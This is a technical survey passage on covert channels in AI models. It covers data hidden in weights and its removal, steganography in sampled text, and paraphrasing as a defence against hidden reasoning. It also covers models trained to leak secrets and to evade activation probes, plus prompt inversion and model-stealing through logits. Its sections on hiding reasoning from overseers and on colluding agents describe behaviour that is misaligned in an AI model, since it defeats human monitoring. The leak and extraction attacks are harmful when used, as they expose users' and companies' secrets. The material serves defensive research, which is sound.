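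| Quantization method | Bits per weight (nominal) | TinyLlama: same top token | Mistral 7B: same top token | Mistral 7B: same top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 97.6% | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 93.2% | 94.9% | 73.8% |
| Q6_K | 6 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 81.1% |

A different top token is not necessarily worse, since two tokens may be nearly tied, so these percentages measure how much the model changed rather than how much quality it lost. One of the 8-bit methods changed the top tokens more than the 6-bit method did, so the number of bits is a poor predictor of how much the model changes.

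At 4 bits the defence is stronger, because a payload of two bits per weight would take up half of the model. But 4-bit storage leaves honest users less precision. Wood and Stringer's comparison stops at six bits, so anyone considering fewer has to test their own model and method on the tasks that matter to them.

Users have to quantize the model themselves, whatever the format, because, as Wood and Stringer point out, an attacker may present a malicious model as a quantized version of a trusted one.

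Quantization is also much less effective against Song and colleagues' other two methods, which hide data in the weights' signs and in their values. Rounding to a coarser grid can turn a small weight into zero, but not a positive weight into a negative one, so most of a message in the signs should survive. A message in the values loses detail, though a picture with 16 shades of grey is still recognizable. Storing one bit in the sign of each weight would hide 8.75 GB in a model with 70 billion weights. Both methods require the attacker to control the training, however, and in one of Song and colleagues' face recognition tests the sign method lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

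### Noise and further training

Replacing the low-order bits of the weights with random bits destroys a message stored only in those bits. Making small random changes to whole weights is a less reliable defense, because an attacker can spread each bit of the message over many weights. Wood and Stringer describe an existing method that does this, MaleficNet, which also uses error correction to help the message survive further training and the removal of unimportant weights.

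By Shannon's formula, an attacker could still get up to 4.4 GB through in a model with 70 billion weights if the added noise were as large as the attacker's changes, and up to 63 MB if it were ten times as large. MaleficNet's developers hid malware samples ranging from a few kilobytes to megabytes. Adding enough noise to rule out such small payloads may harm the model, even though the attacker's changes can be far too small to affect its accuracy.

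Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, also alters the weights. In FP32, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so almost any update scrambles the lowest bits. In BF16 they are 1/128 apart, and rounding cancels an update smaller than 1/256, so light training can leave many weights unchanged. Many users also fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices, and keep the original weights frozen, so a payload in those weights stays intact. Fine-tuning also needs training data and computing time, and it changes what the model does, so it makes little sense as a cleaning step for someone who wants the model as it is.

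### Looking for the payload

A defender could instead try to detect which models contain hidden data. Song and colleagues compared the weight distributions of honest and manipulated models. Honest weights followed a bell curve around zero. Hiding data in the weights' values produced a very different shape, and hiding it in their signs packed the weights more tightly around zero. To use this as a test, a defender must know what the distribution would look like without manipulation, which is difficult for a new model.

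Low-order bits are harder to check because they look random even in an unaltered model, as a well-encrypted message does. In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023), Gilkarov and Dubin found that their detectors did poorly when the attacker used only the lowest bits, but were almost perfectly accurate when the message reached the higher ones. Detection therefore works best for large payloads. In *Model X-Ray* (2024), the same researchers sought a detector that needs only a few training examples.

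Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, argued for treating every model from outside as suspect and disarming it without first looking for a payload, because there are so many ways to hide data. Wiping the low-order bits is one way to disarm a model, and another changes no digits.

### The order of the weights

The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary. Each unit has a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing ones. If a program moves both to a new position together, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, and the network computes the same function. Three units can be ordered in six ways, so their order can carry log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The order of n units can carry log₂ n! bits, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

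Wood and Stringer used this freedom to hide data in language models and to remove it. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, each with 14,336 units that a program can reorder, which gives about 177,000 bits per layer. The program can also reorder the 4,096 numbers that pass from one layer to the next, but every layer has to use the same order, so this adds only 43,250 bits across the whole model. The total capacity is 714 KB.

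| Model | Capacity of the ordering |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.17 MB |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.8 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.7 MB |

GPT-OSS 120B can hold more hidden data in its ordering than a much larger model because each of its 36 layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, each with its own ordering. In the 70-billion-weight model, two spare bits per weight would hold over 4,500 times as much as the ordering. The ordering has enough room for malware or a set of passwords, but far too little for another model of comparable size.

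This channel is unusual because its capacity depends on the number of units, not the number of digits in each weight. A model in an 8-bit format has as many possible orderings of its units as the same model in FP32, provided that no two rows of weights are identical. Quantization does destroy an existing message, because the receiver works out each unit's place by sorting the rows according to an agreed rule, and rounding changes the values that rule uses. But someone who can reorder the quantized model's units can write a new message.

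To test the full capacity, Wood and Stringer padded a 703,718-byte animated image to fill the available space in Mistral 7B, hid it there, and recovered it without error. The altered model's top token matched the original's at 98.7% of positions.

They also conclude that defenders can't rely on detection. With three units, a two-bit message uses only four of the six possible orders. A defender who knows the sorting rule could accept only models in the other two orders, which never carry a message. If the sender and receiver sort by a secret key, the defender can't tell which orders those are, and a message looks just like a random arrangement. This argument assumes that honest training favours no particular order and that the defender has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

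### Shuffling as a defence

A defender can remove such a message by shuffling the units again. Shuffling also disrupts payloads in low-order bits and signs, because the receiver expects each piece in a certain place. In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) tried this defence on simpler networks. In *NeuPerm*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) extended it to language models, but according to Wood and Stringer, the NeuPerm method moved only about 60% of the weights.

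Wood and Stringer tested both approaches on TinyLlama with four kinds of payload. The older method removed every payload from the main feed-forward layers and none from the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, it removed the payload in 77% to 98% of trials. It failed in the rest because it could only shuffle four large blocks. A random shuffle leaves the first block in place a quarter of the time, and a small payload inside that block then survives.

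The new method reorders all parts of the network and rejects any shuffle that leaves an item in its original place. About 37% of random shuffles of many items move every item, so the method needs fewer than three attempts on average. It removed the payload in every trial.

Shuffling would not change the model's output if arithmetic were exact, but sums taken in a new order round differently, so the logits shift slightly. In the worst of five shuffles, the top token stayed the same at 98.7% of positions in TinyLlama and 98.6% in Mistral 7B, slightly more often than with the mildest 8-bit quantization. When the full probabilities for possible next tokens were compared, the shuffled Mistral differed from the original about twice as much as the 8-bit version did, though both differences were small. GPT-OSS 20B kept the same top token at about 97% of positions.

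When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama in FP32 instead of BF16, the top token matched at 100% of positions, which confirms that rounding caused the differences. A defender with the extra memory and computation that FP32 requires can therefore avoid nearly all of them.

The shuffling defence requires new work for each network design, because the program depends on the network's structure. Shuffling also scatters a message in the low-order bits rather than erasing it. *Find the Lady* (2023) presents a method for restoring the original order of shuffled units, even after noise or fine-tuning has altered them, so that owners can check a watermark in their model. An accomplice with a similar method might be able to reassemble a scattered payload, so wiping the low-order bits as well is a sensible precaution.

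### Information the model has learned

All of these defences try to change how a model's weights are written while preserving its behaviour, so they offer no protection if the secret is part of that behaviour.

In Song and colleagues' fourth method, the attacker never sees the weights. The supplier's code adds artificial examples to the training data and uses their labels to encode private records. The model memorizes these labels while learning its real task. Later, the attacker submits the same artificial inputs as an ordinary customer and reads the records from the answers. Each answer revealed only one bit, but with 170,000 inputs the attacker could recover 17 complete face images from the training set of a network that classifies faces as male or female. Accuracy on the real task fell by half a percentage point. The weights showed no visible abnormality because the training was normal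 apart from the added data.

That is about 0.4 bits per weight, far below the 20 that the low-order method used in the same network. But a defender cannot remove the hidden data by rounding the weights unless the rounding is coarse enough to damage what the model has learned. In one experiment, Song and colleagues found that smaller networks memorized less while performing about as well on their real task, so choosing a model no larger than necessary limits this channel.

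Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained a second network into the weights of an ordinary image classifier. The two networks share their weights, but the hidden one uses them in a different order set by a secret key. Guo and colleagues fitted four image tasks into a single network of 25.6 million weights, each with its own ordering. Accuracy was within 0.7 points of what the same network achieved when trained on one task alone.

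They also proved that determining whether a suitable ordering exists is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and a particular hidden network may still be detectable. Shuffling the units should also scramble the hidden network, because the key refers to fixed positions. Shuffling would not affect a secret that the model reveals through its normal answers, or traits that one model passes to another through training data.

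A defender can look for secrets of that kind in the model's internal activity. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes language models trained to carry a 32-bit secret in their answers, and a way to detect it with probes, small statistical models that try to read information from the activity in each layer. In one group of these models, two kinds of probe together caught every model, but neither kind did so alone. The simpler, linear probe caught a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the other missed, but it missed Qwen3 14B, which the other caught. The detector also needs the original model without the secret to set its alarm threshold, and someone who downloads a model from an unknown source may not have the original.

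## Messages in the random choices of text, and paraphrasing as a remedy, 2018 to 2026

A language model's output can carry hidden data even if nobody has changed the model's weights. At many positions in a text, several next tokens would fit, and the software picks one at random. Someone who controls these picks can use them to encode the data.

Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and has four candidates for the next word. The sender and receiver have agreed which bits each word stands for.

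| Next word | Probability | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/2 | 0 |
| warm | 1/4 | 10 |
| dry | 1/8 | 110 |
| mild | 1/8 | 111 |

The sender encrypts the message first, so its bits look random. Half the time the next bit is 0 and the sender writes "sunny". A quarter of the time the next two bits are 10 and the sender writes "warm". The other two words, one of which is "mild", each encode three bits and appear an eighth of the time. Each word therefore appears exactly as often as it would in ordinary text. The average word carries ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is also the entropy of the choice. A sender who used all four words equally often could hide two bits per word, but "mild" would then appear twice as often as it should.

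When the next word is nearly certain, there is almost no choice to make. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Tyrannosaurus" in an encyclopedia, which is almost always followed by "Rex".

Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, measured how much choice a real model has in picking each token. They had Llama 2 7B write 2,200 humorous stories in the style of Shakespeare at a temperature of 1.1, and recorded the probabilities at about a million positions. The average entropy was 1.15 bits per token. At about 40% of positions only one token was possible under their settings, and the others averaged 1.93 bits. A sender cannot raise the capacity much by increasing the temperature, because above about 1.3 the model may produce gibberish.

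Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of whole answers from the chat version of the same model. It averaged 783 bits for general questions and 521 bits for maths questions. A perfect scheme could therefore hide, on average, about 98 characters of plain text in a general answer, which had an average length of 1,274 characters.

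### When a hidden message leaves no trace

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how visible a hidden message is. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, adopt his definition. Let p be the probability of a text under honest sampling, and q its probability when the sender hides messages. The divergence between the two is

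D = Σ p log₂(p/q),

summed over all possible texts. A scheme is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero, which means that the two distributions are identical.

The code in the table has a divergence of zero. For the sender who uses the four words equally often, the divergence is ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + 2 × ⅛ log₂ ½ = 0.25 bits per word. An observer who knows both distributions and starts with even odds would typically reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 after 40 such words. With a perfectly secure scheme, the odds stay even, and Wang and Moulin write in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the hidden message.

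Cachin's definition covers observers with unlimited computing power. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered observers with limited computing power and proved that, in their model, secret and robust steganography exists if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. "Robust" means that hidden messages can survive a warden who crosses out or alters passages to stop them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern encryption depends on them.

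The early provable schemes were impractical for ordinary language. A typical one drew tokens at random until one matched the next hidden bit, and it failed whenever the next token was nearly certain. These schemes also needed a source of realistic text. From 2017, language-processing researchers used neural networks as that source, but most of their schemes distorted the word frequencies.

Kaptchuk and colleagues combined the two lines of work in Meteor, which they designed to help people communicate under censorship. Meteor replaces the random number that normally selects each token with encrypted message bits. A receiver with the same model, key and preceding text can recover some of those bits from the selected token. The number of bits varies with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, so a token with probability 1 carries none. The security proof is a reduction showing that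 anyone who could distinguish Meteor's text from the model's honest output could also distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from true randomness.

Meteor hid 3.09 bits per token in text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A 160-byte message needed 1,976 bytes of text. Meteor hid 0.64 bits per character with a smaller model trained on Wikipedia, and 0.21 with one trained on the rigid headers of web requests. Kaptchuk and colleagues also compared the output of several schemes with GPT-2's distribution.

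| Method | Hidden bits per token | Measured divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | none | 0.040 |
| Meteor | 3.09 | 0.045 |
| Arithmetic coding | 4.82 | 0.082 |
| Huffman coding | 2.31 | 0.851 |
| Fixed groups of words | 3.00 | 2.594 |

Ordinary sampling gets a nonzero score because a finite sample never matches the probabilities exactly. Meteor comes close to that score but uses only about half of the 6.30 bits of entropy available per token in this test. Arithmetic coding hides more data, but it reuses random bits, which an observer with access to the model can exploit.

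### The most a perfect scheme can carry

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues worked out how much a perfectly secure scheme can hide. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint probability table for encrypted messages and texts that keeps the original overall probability of each. They also proved that such a scheme carries the most information if and only if its coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy.

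The weather example shows why. Three encrypted bits can form eight strings, each with probability 1/8. The code assigns four of them to "sunny", two to "warm" and one each to "dry" and "mild". The information that gets through is the entropy of the strings plus the entropy of the words minus their joint entropy, or 3 + 1.75 − 3 = 1.75 bits. If the sender ignored the message and picked words at random with the same probabilities, the table would still be a coupling and the text would look the same, but the joint entropy would rise to 4.75 bits and no information would get through.

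Finding the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest possible joint entropy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied one of them repeatedly to hide random 80-bit messages in the output of GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The divergence was no larger than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, and many orders of magnitude smaller than with Meteor or arithmetic coding. At its most thorough setting, the method also hid more bits per token than the competing methods in all three kinds of output.

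That setting took about ten times as long as running the model itself. The GPT-2 tests also restricted sampling to the more probable tokens. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) objects that the method makes some bit errors and is too slow for practical use with a full vocabulary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had measured an error rate below one in a million bits at their chosen setting.

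Gaure and colleagues examined the trade-off between speed and secrecy in a simpler scheme that divides the tokens into groups of nearly equal probability. Exactly equal groups are rare, and accepting less equal ones raises the rate of hidden bits per token but skews the word frequencies. An observer needs roughly 1/δ² tokens to notice a skew of δ, so a skew of one percentage point takes about 10,000 tokens to detect. Over a million tokens, the text began to look like ordinary sampling only when the rate fell below half a bit per token, and slight traces remained even at 0.46 bits.

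No filter that only looks for odd text can therefore catch an ideal scheme. The guarantee is relative to the model's honest output, so a reader may still recognise the text as machine-written, but that reveals nothing on a service that sells machine-written text. The sender must also control the random draws, because a verifier who knows the seed can replay them and see which token an honest server would have picked. Cachin's definition also assumes that the text reaches the receiver unchanged.

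### Rewriting the answer

Paraphrasing removes that last condition. A trusted model rewords each answer before anyone outside sees it, replacing many of the sender's choices with its own. As with noise, a trusted party has to apply the paraphrasing after the sender has finished. The schemes above are especially fragile because their receiver has to retrace the text token by token, and one changed word disrupts everything after it.

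Roger and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were mainly concerned with hidden reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can read those steps to see what the model is doing. If a model hid some of its reasoning in its choice of words, overseers reading the steps would miss it.

Roger and Greenblatt began by showing that a model can learn to store an intermediate result in its choice of wording. They gave GPT-3.5 political questions from users whose short biographies revealed their views only indirectly, through a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age. To agree with the user, the model had to work out the election year. They trained it to begin its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different year. Storing the year this way let the model agree with users 80%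 of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Opening sentences chosen at random brought no improvement. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn the code reliably.

To test paraphrasing, they built six hiding schemes that they expected to be stronger than anything a model of the time would learn by itself. Two shifted the probabilities of tokens, as watermarks do. For the other four, they instructed a model to hide the message in an invented acronym, a stated age, the choice of opening sentence or a code it devised itself. In most tests GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. They then used a decoder to try to recover the message, and GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers. The questions came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and AQUA-RAT, a set of maths problems.

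Almost every scheme transmitted fewer than two bits per answer through the paraphraser, or about three bits per kilobyte of text, while the entropy of the general answers was about 600 bits per kilobyte. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most transmitted more than one bit per answer.

These figures are averages, which can hide rare successes. If an n-bit message arrives intact with frequency f and turns into noise otherwise, the capacity is approximately fn − H(f), where H(f) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability f. A 30-bit message that survives in 8% of answers gives 2.0 bits per answer, the same as a two-bit message that always survives. At three bits per kilobyte, stealing the one-terabyte model from the first section would take 2.7 petabytes of text, but two colluding agents might pass a yes or no in a single answer.

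### What paraphrasing costs

Paraphrasing lowered the rate at which the judge preferred the model's answers by 8% on the general questions, and reduced performance very little on the maths problems. The paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, was doing more than solving the problems again. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where the exact wording matters, as in poetry. Paraphrasing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 added 5% to the cost of an answer, at October 2023 prices, and 50% to the waiting time.

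The paraphraser has to be weak enough that its owner can trust it not to read a hidden message and pass it on, but a weak model makes mistakes. For example, it may not be able to distinguish an unfamiliar acronym from an invented one. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver each independently recognise a hidden n-bit message in a fraction q of answers. The message gets through when the receiver recognises it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits per answer. For n = 30 and q = 10%, that is 2.7 bits.

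To close this gap, Roger and Greenblatt added a second check that penalised suspicious-looking answers, which ruled out the blatant acronyms. A more cautious version of the scheme, which used an acronym only when its own check found nothing suspicious, still got an average of two bits through. The headline figure of three bits per kilobyte therefore depends on both paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal answers.

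How well paraphrasing works also depends on the gap in capability between the strongest model in use and the strongest one its owners trust. If the gap is large, the trusted model may introduce errors when it paraphrases answers that are beyond its ability. In computer code, for instance, the order of two function calls could carry a bit of a hidden message, and a weak model may not be able to determine whether swapping them is safe.

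### Codes in the meaning

A paraphraser preserves the meaning of a text, so information hidden in the meaning survives. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested this with four recent open-weight models on the MATH-500 mathematics problems and the GPQA science problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning in steps, then edited each step to show or lack a certain habit of reasoning, depending on a random bit. The texts held 4.4 to 6.4 bits on average. For comparison, the models also hid bits in set phrases. The same model then paraphrased the text and tried to decode the hidden bits. The table shows how often the whole message survived.

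| Model | MATH-500: habit | MATH-500: phrase | GPQA: habit | GPQA: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54% | 18% | 99% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 78% | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 66% | 43% | 89% | 76% |

Codes in the meaning survived better than set phrases in every case, but the phrases also survived surprisingly often. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, even the weakest GPQA result for phrases amounts to almost three bits per text, more than nearly all of Roger and Greenblatt's own schemes achieved. How well the defence works evidently depends on which model does the paraphrasing. When Zhou and May had MiMo paraphrase the other models' texts, recovery on MATH-500 rose by 29 points for Qwen3.5 and fell by 38 for DeepSeek.

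Telling the paraphraser which habit to remove helped much more. On GPQA, the share of messages that survived fell from 99% to 41% for GPT-OSS, from 92% to 20% for Qwen3.5 and from 89% to 20% for MiMo. The receiver then got 27% to 37% of the bits wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors affect ones and zeros equally often, the channel can still carry roughly 0.2 to 0.7 bits per text. A sender could therefore still get a short message through by repeating it enough times. The defender also has to know or guess the habit. Zhou and May tested this defence on only one habit and one set of problems.

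A more drastic remedy would be to forbid written reasoning. In the three models that Zhou and May tested this way, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 points on GPQA and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500. The hidden code hardly affected the usefulness of the reasoning, since models that read the encoded or paraphrased steps scored within about one point of those that read the originals.

The experiment shows that models can use such a code when instructed to, but not that any model does so unprompted. Zhou and May did not test whether an observer could tell the encoded texts from ordinary ones.

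### Models trained to leak

The provable schemes require control of the sampling software. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) showed in *TrojanStego* that an attacker can instead train a model to hide information in its output. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model, a company runs it on its own machines to process confidential documents, and the attacker reads the secrets from the text that the company sends out or publishes.

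Meier and colleagues split the vocabulary in half, so that each token stands for a 0 or a 1. They trained two models of about 8 billion weights to take a 32-bit secret from the prompt and hide it in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Llama 8B delivered new secrets without error 87% of the time on familiar prompts and 56% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

This scheme is far from perfectly secure. Human readers who knew that some texts came from a compromised model identified about 80% of texts correctly, often by noticing misspellings or odd capital letters. The models also did worse on a test of following precise instructions, with the fully retrained Llama scoring 19% lower than the original and Ministral 8B scoring 55% lower.

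Further training on ordinary examples removed the behaviour. After about 1,500 examples, the models got only 65% of the bits right and reproduced no complete secret, and after 7,000 they did no better than chance. Fine-tuning works better here than against data stored in low-order bits, because the leak is a learned behaviour that new training can overwrite.

Meier and colleagues also tested robustness by decoding from later parts of the answer, where the model repeats the secret. Llama still got about 96% of the bits right after the first 64 tokens. The secret can therefore survive the loss of the opening words if a long enough passage stays intact. This result doesn't show that the secret survives rewording, and Meier and colleagues call paraphrasing an effective defence.

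### Looking inside the model

Comparing a suspect model's output with the original's does little to detect hidden messages, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes word frequencies. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) proved that a fine-tuned model can hide large amounts of data while its divergence from the original stays within the normal range for fine-tuning. They also replaced the code in TrojanStego, which anyone could work out from the output, with a keyed one that is harder to decipher. In most of their tests, the models learned the new code better than the old one.

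Westphal and colleagues' detector reads the model's internal activity instead, because a model has to keep a secret available while spelling it out. They trained linear probes to recover the secret from the activity in each layer. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33% more accurate on the leaking models than on the originals. The method worked even when the defender could not decode the output.

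The sequel, *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested this detector against an attacker who expects it. The two kinds of probe had together caught all five ordinary leaking models, but they caught none after adversarial training. The retrained models still delivered the complete secret in 58% to 79% of answers, and their average score on six ability tests was one to eight points lower than the originals'.

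According to the paper's theory, such a model must mix the secret with its free choices of phrasing, so that neither part alone reveals the secret. The researchers therefore gave the models prompts built on a fixed sentence template in which only the topic words varied. With less freedom of phrasing available, both kinds of probe could again detect all five models.

Probes are suited to secrets that the model itself encodes. If an intruder on the server replaces the random draws, the weights are unchanged and the model need not represent the message internally. The defender also has to train the probes on prompts with known secrets, so a probe that finds leaked passwords may miss other leaks.

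### Numbers that have to stay exact

A paraphraser can reword the text around a number, but it has to copy the number itself. Paraphrasing USWest's bid of $313,378 would have left the code 378 unchanged. Rounding the bid to $313,000 would have removed the code but also changed the offer.

Numbers can therefore carry more hidden information than the prose around them. Even rounded to one decimal, the rudeness score from the first section can carry 3.5 bits, more than almost all of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes conveyed in a whole paraphrased answer. Their check for suspicious answers was meant to catch numbers with conspicuously many digits, but many calculations with no hidden message also produce long decimals.

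Some numbers cannot be rounded. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of the large primes used in encryption, which become useless if a single digit changes. A weak paraphraser may be unable to produce a replacement prime, even if it identifies the original as possibly containing a message. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising any prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library. A trusted program could also generate the prime, so that the model has no digits to choose.

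## What logits and log-probabilities carry, 2023 to 2026

A language model's logits do not appear in its text, but some services return some of them to customers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token the model picks can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). The full set of logits at each position takes up about 2 million bits in BF16 (128,000 × 16). A sender who controlled only the lowest bit of each logit could hide 128,000 bits at every position, about 7,500 times as much as in the token. Few users would notice, since flipping that bit in a logit between 4 and 8 shifts the token's odds by only about 3%.

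Most services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the first section become −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

The logits take up 2 million bits, but without tampering they can carry no more information than the hidden state, the much shorter list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes them. If the model's width (the length of that list) is 4,096 and each number has 16 bits, the hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, about 3% of the size of the logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to compress log-probabilities without loss. A sender who alters the logits directly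 can exceed 65,536 bits, but the altered logits no longer fit the pattern that the last layer imposes, and an auditor who knows the pattern could spot any change larger than a rounding error. Logits computed from an altered hidden state still fit the pattern, so this check would not detect them.

A covert channel of this kind needs a sender who deliberately alters the numbers. Most research on logits concerns leaks without a sender, in which a customer learns something secret from unaltered numbers.

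### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many companies put a hidden prompt containing their own instructions before the customer's text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that much of this prompt can be recovered from next-token probabilities. They first replaced one word near the beginning of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. Many words later, the swap barely affected which tokens were likely, but it still changed many of the bits in the 16-bit probabilities. Much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

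Morris and colleagues then trained a small model on 2.33 million prompts to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities. Given the full list of 32,000 probabilities at a single position, it recovered 27% of the prompts to Llama 2 7B word for word, and 23% for the chat version. A similar model given only the text of the chat version's answers recovered none.

Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the probabilities at up to 64 positions, since a model may not draw on some parts of the prompt until later in its answer. For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 23% to 51% on prompts similar to the training data, and from 17% to 60% on a separate set of coding prompts. For Llama 3, recovery on the first kind of prompt was lower, at 33%. With compression, the attack would need about 4,600 values per position for GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 100,277.

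### Why a model's width shows

The same pattern in the logits reveals facts about the model, such as its width, which is the number of values in its hidden state. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the last layer turns them into three logits: a, b and a + b. An outsider who sees the lists (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can build every other list from them. For example, (3, 2, 5) is three times the first plus twice the second. However many lists the outsider collects, only two are independent, so the outsider can infer that the model's width is two.

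The logits are ℓ = Wh, where h is the hidden state and W is a table with one row per token and one column per hidden number. The number of independent lists of logits cannot exceed the number of columns in W. Because of rounding, no list is an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured how much each additional independent direction contributes and looked for a sudden drop. In five of six open models, the drop came within one of the true hidden width. In the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

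Quantizing the weights did not hide the model's width, because it does not change the number of columns in W. Carlini and colleagues found the same width for Llama 7B, with the same number of queries, whether they stored each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits.

The lists also reveal W itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers measured the costs for the last layer on the first two models and estimated them for the others.

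| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

In a model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, the last layer has only about 410 million weights, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, so it does not give a thief a working copy of the model.

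At the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) collected nearly 6,000 full lists of log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The drop in singular values that indicates the model's width came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, though a model with many experts could have more. The service also answered identical queries with slightly different numbers, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware, so Finlayson and colleagues had to work out which lists belonged together.

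### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that returned the full list of logits. Both teams reconstructed it using logit bias, an option that lets customers add a number to a token's logit, for instance to ban a word. If a service returns the five highest log-probabilities, a customer can use logit bias to bring other tokens into the top five.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. According to Nazir and colleagues, OpenAI's interface still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token in 2025. With these two features, an attacker can find any other token's value by trial and error, though each extra digit takes more queries.

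A service that returns only text still leaks its logits, but more slowly, if it lets customers set logit bias. With five log-probabilities per answer, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits to 23 bits of precision using a quarter of a query per logit. Without log-probabilities, their best method took 3.7 queries per logit and reached 18 bits. They also proved that no method can do much better. If a customer can adjust 300 tokens at a time, each answer carries about log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits, so 18 bits of precision require at least three queries per logit, assuming that logits are spread evenly over their range. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a service like gpt-3.5-turbo, withholding log-probabilities would raise the cost of mapping the model's output pattern from $512 to $16,384.

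Removing logit bias is more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists without it. But customers use logit bias to control what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve one common use. They also showed that a provider can disguise a model's width by adding small random components to the last layer. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

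### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also use a model's outputs for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher from either the tokens the teacher picked or its probabilities. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits of its teacher that are unrelated to the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the team filtered out numbers with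 negative associations.

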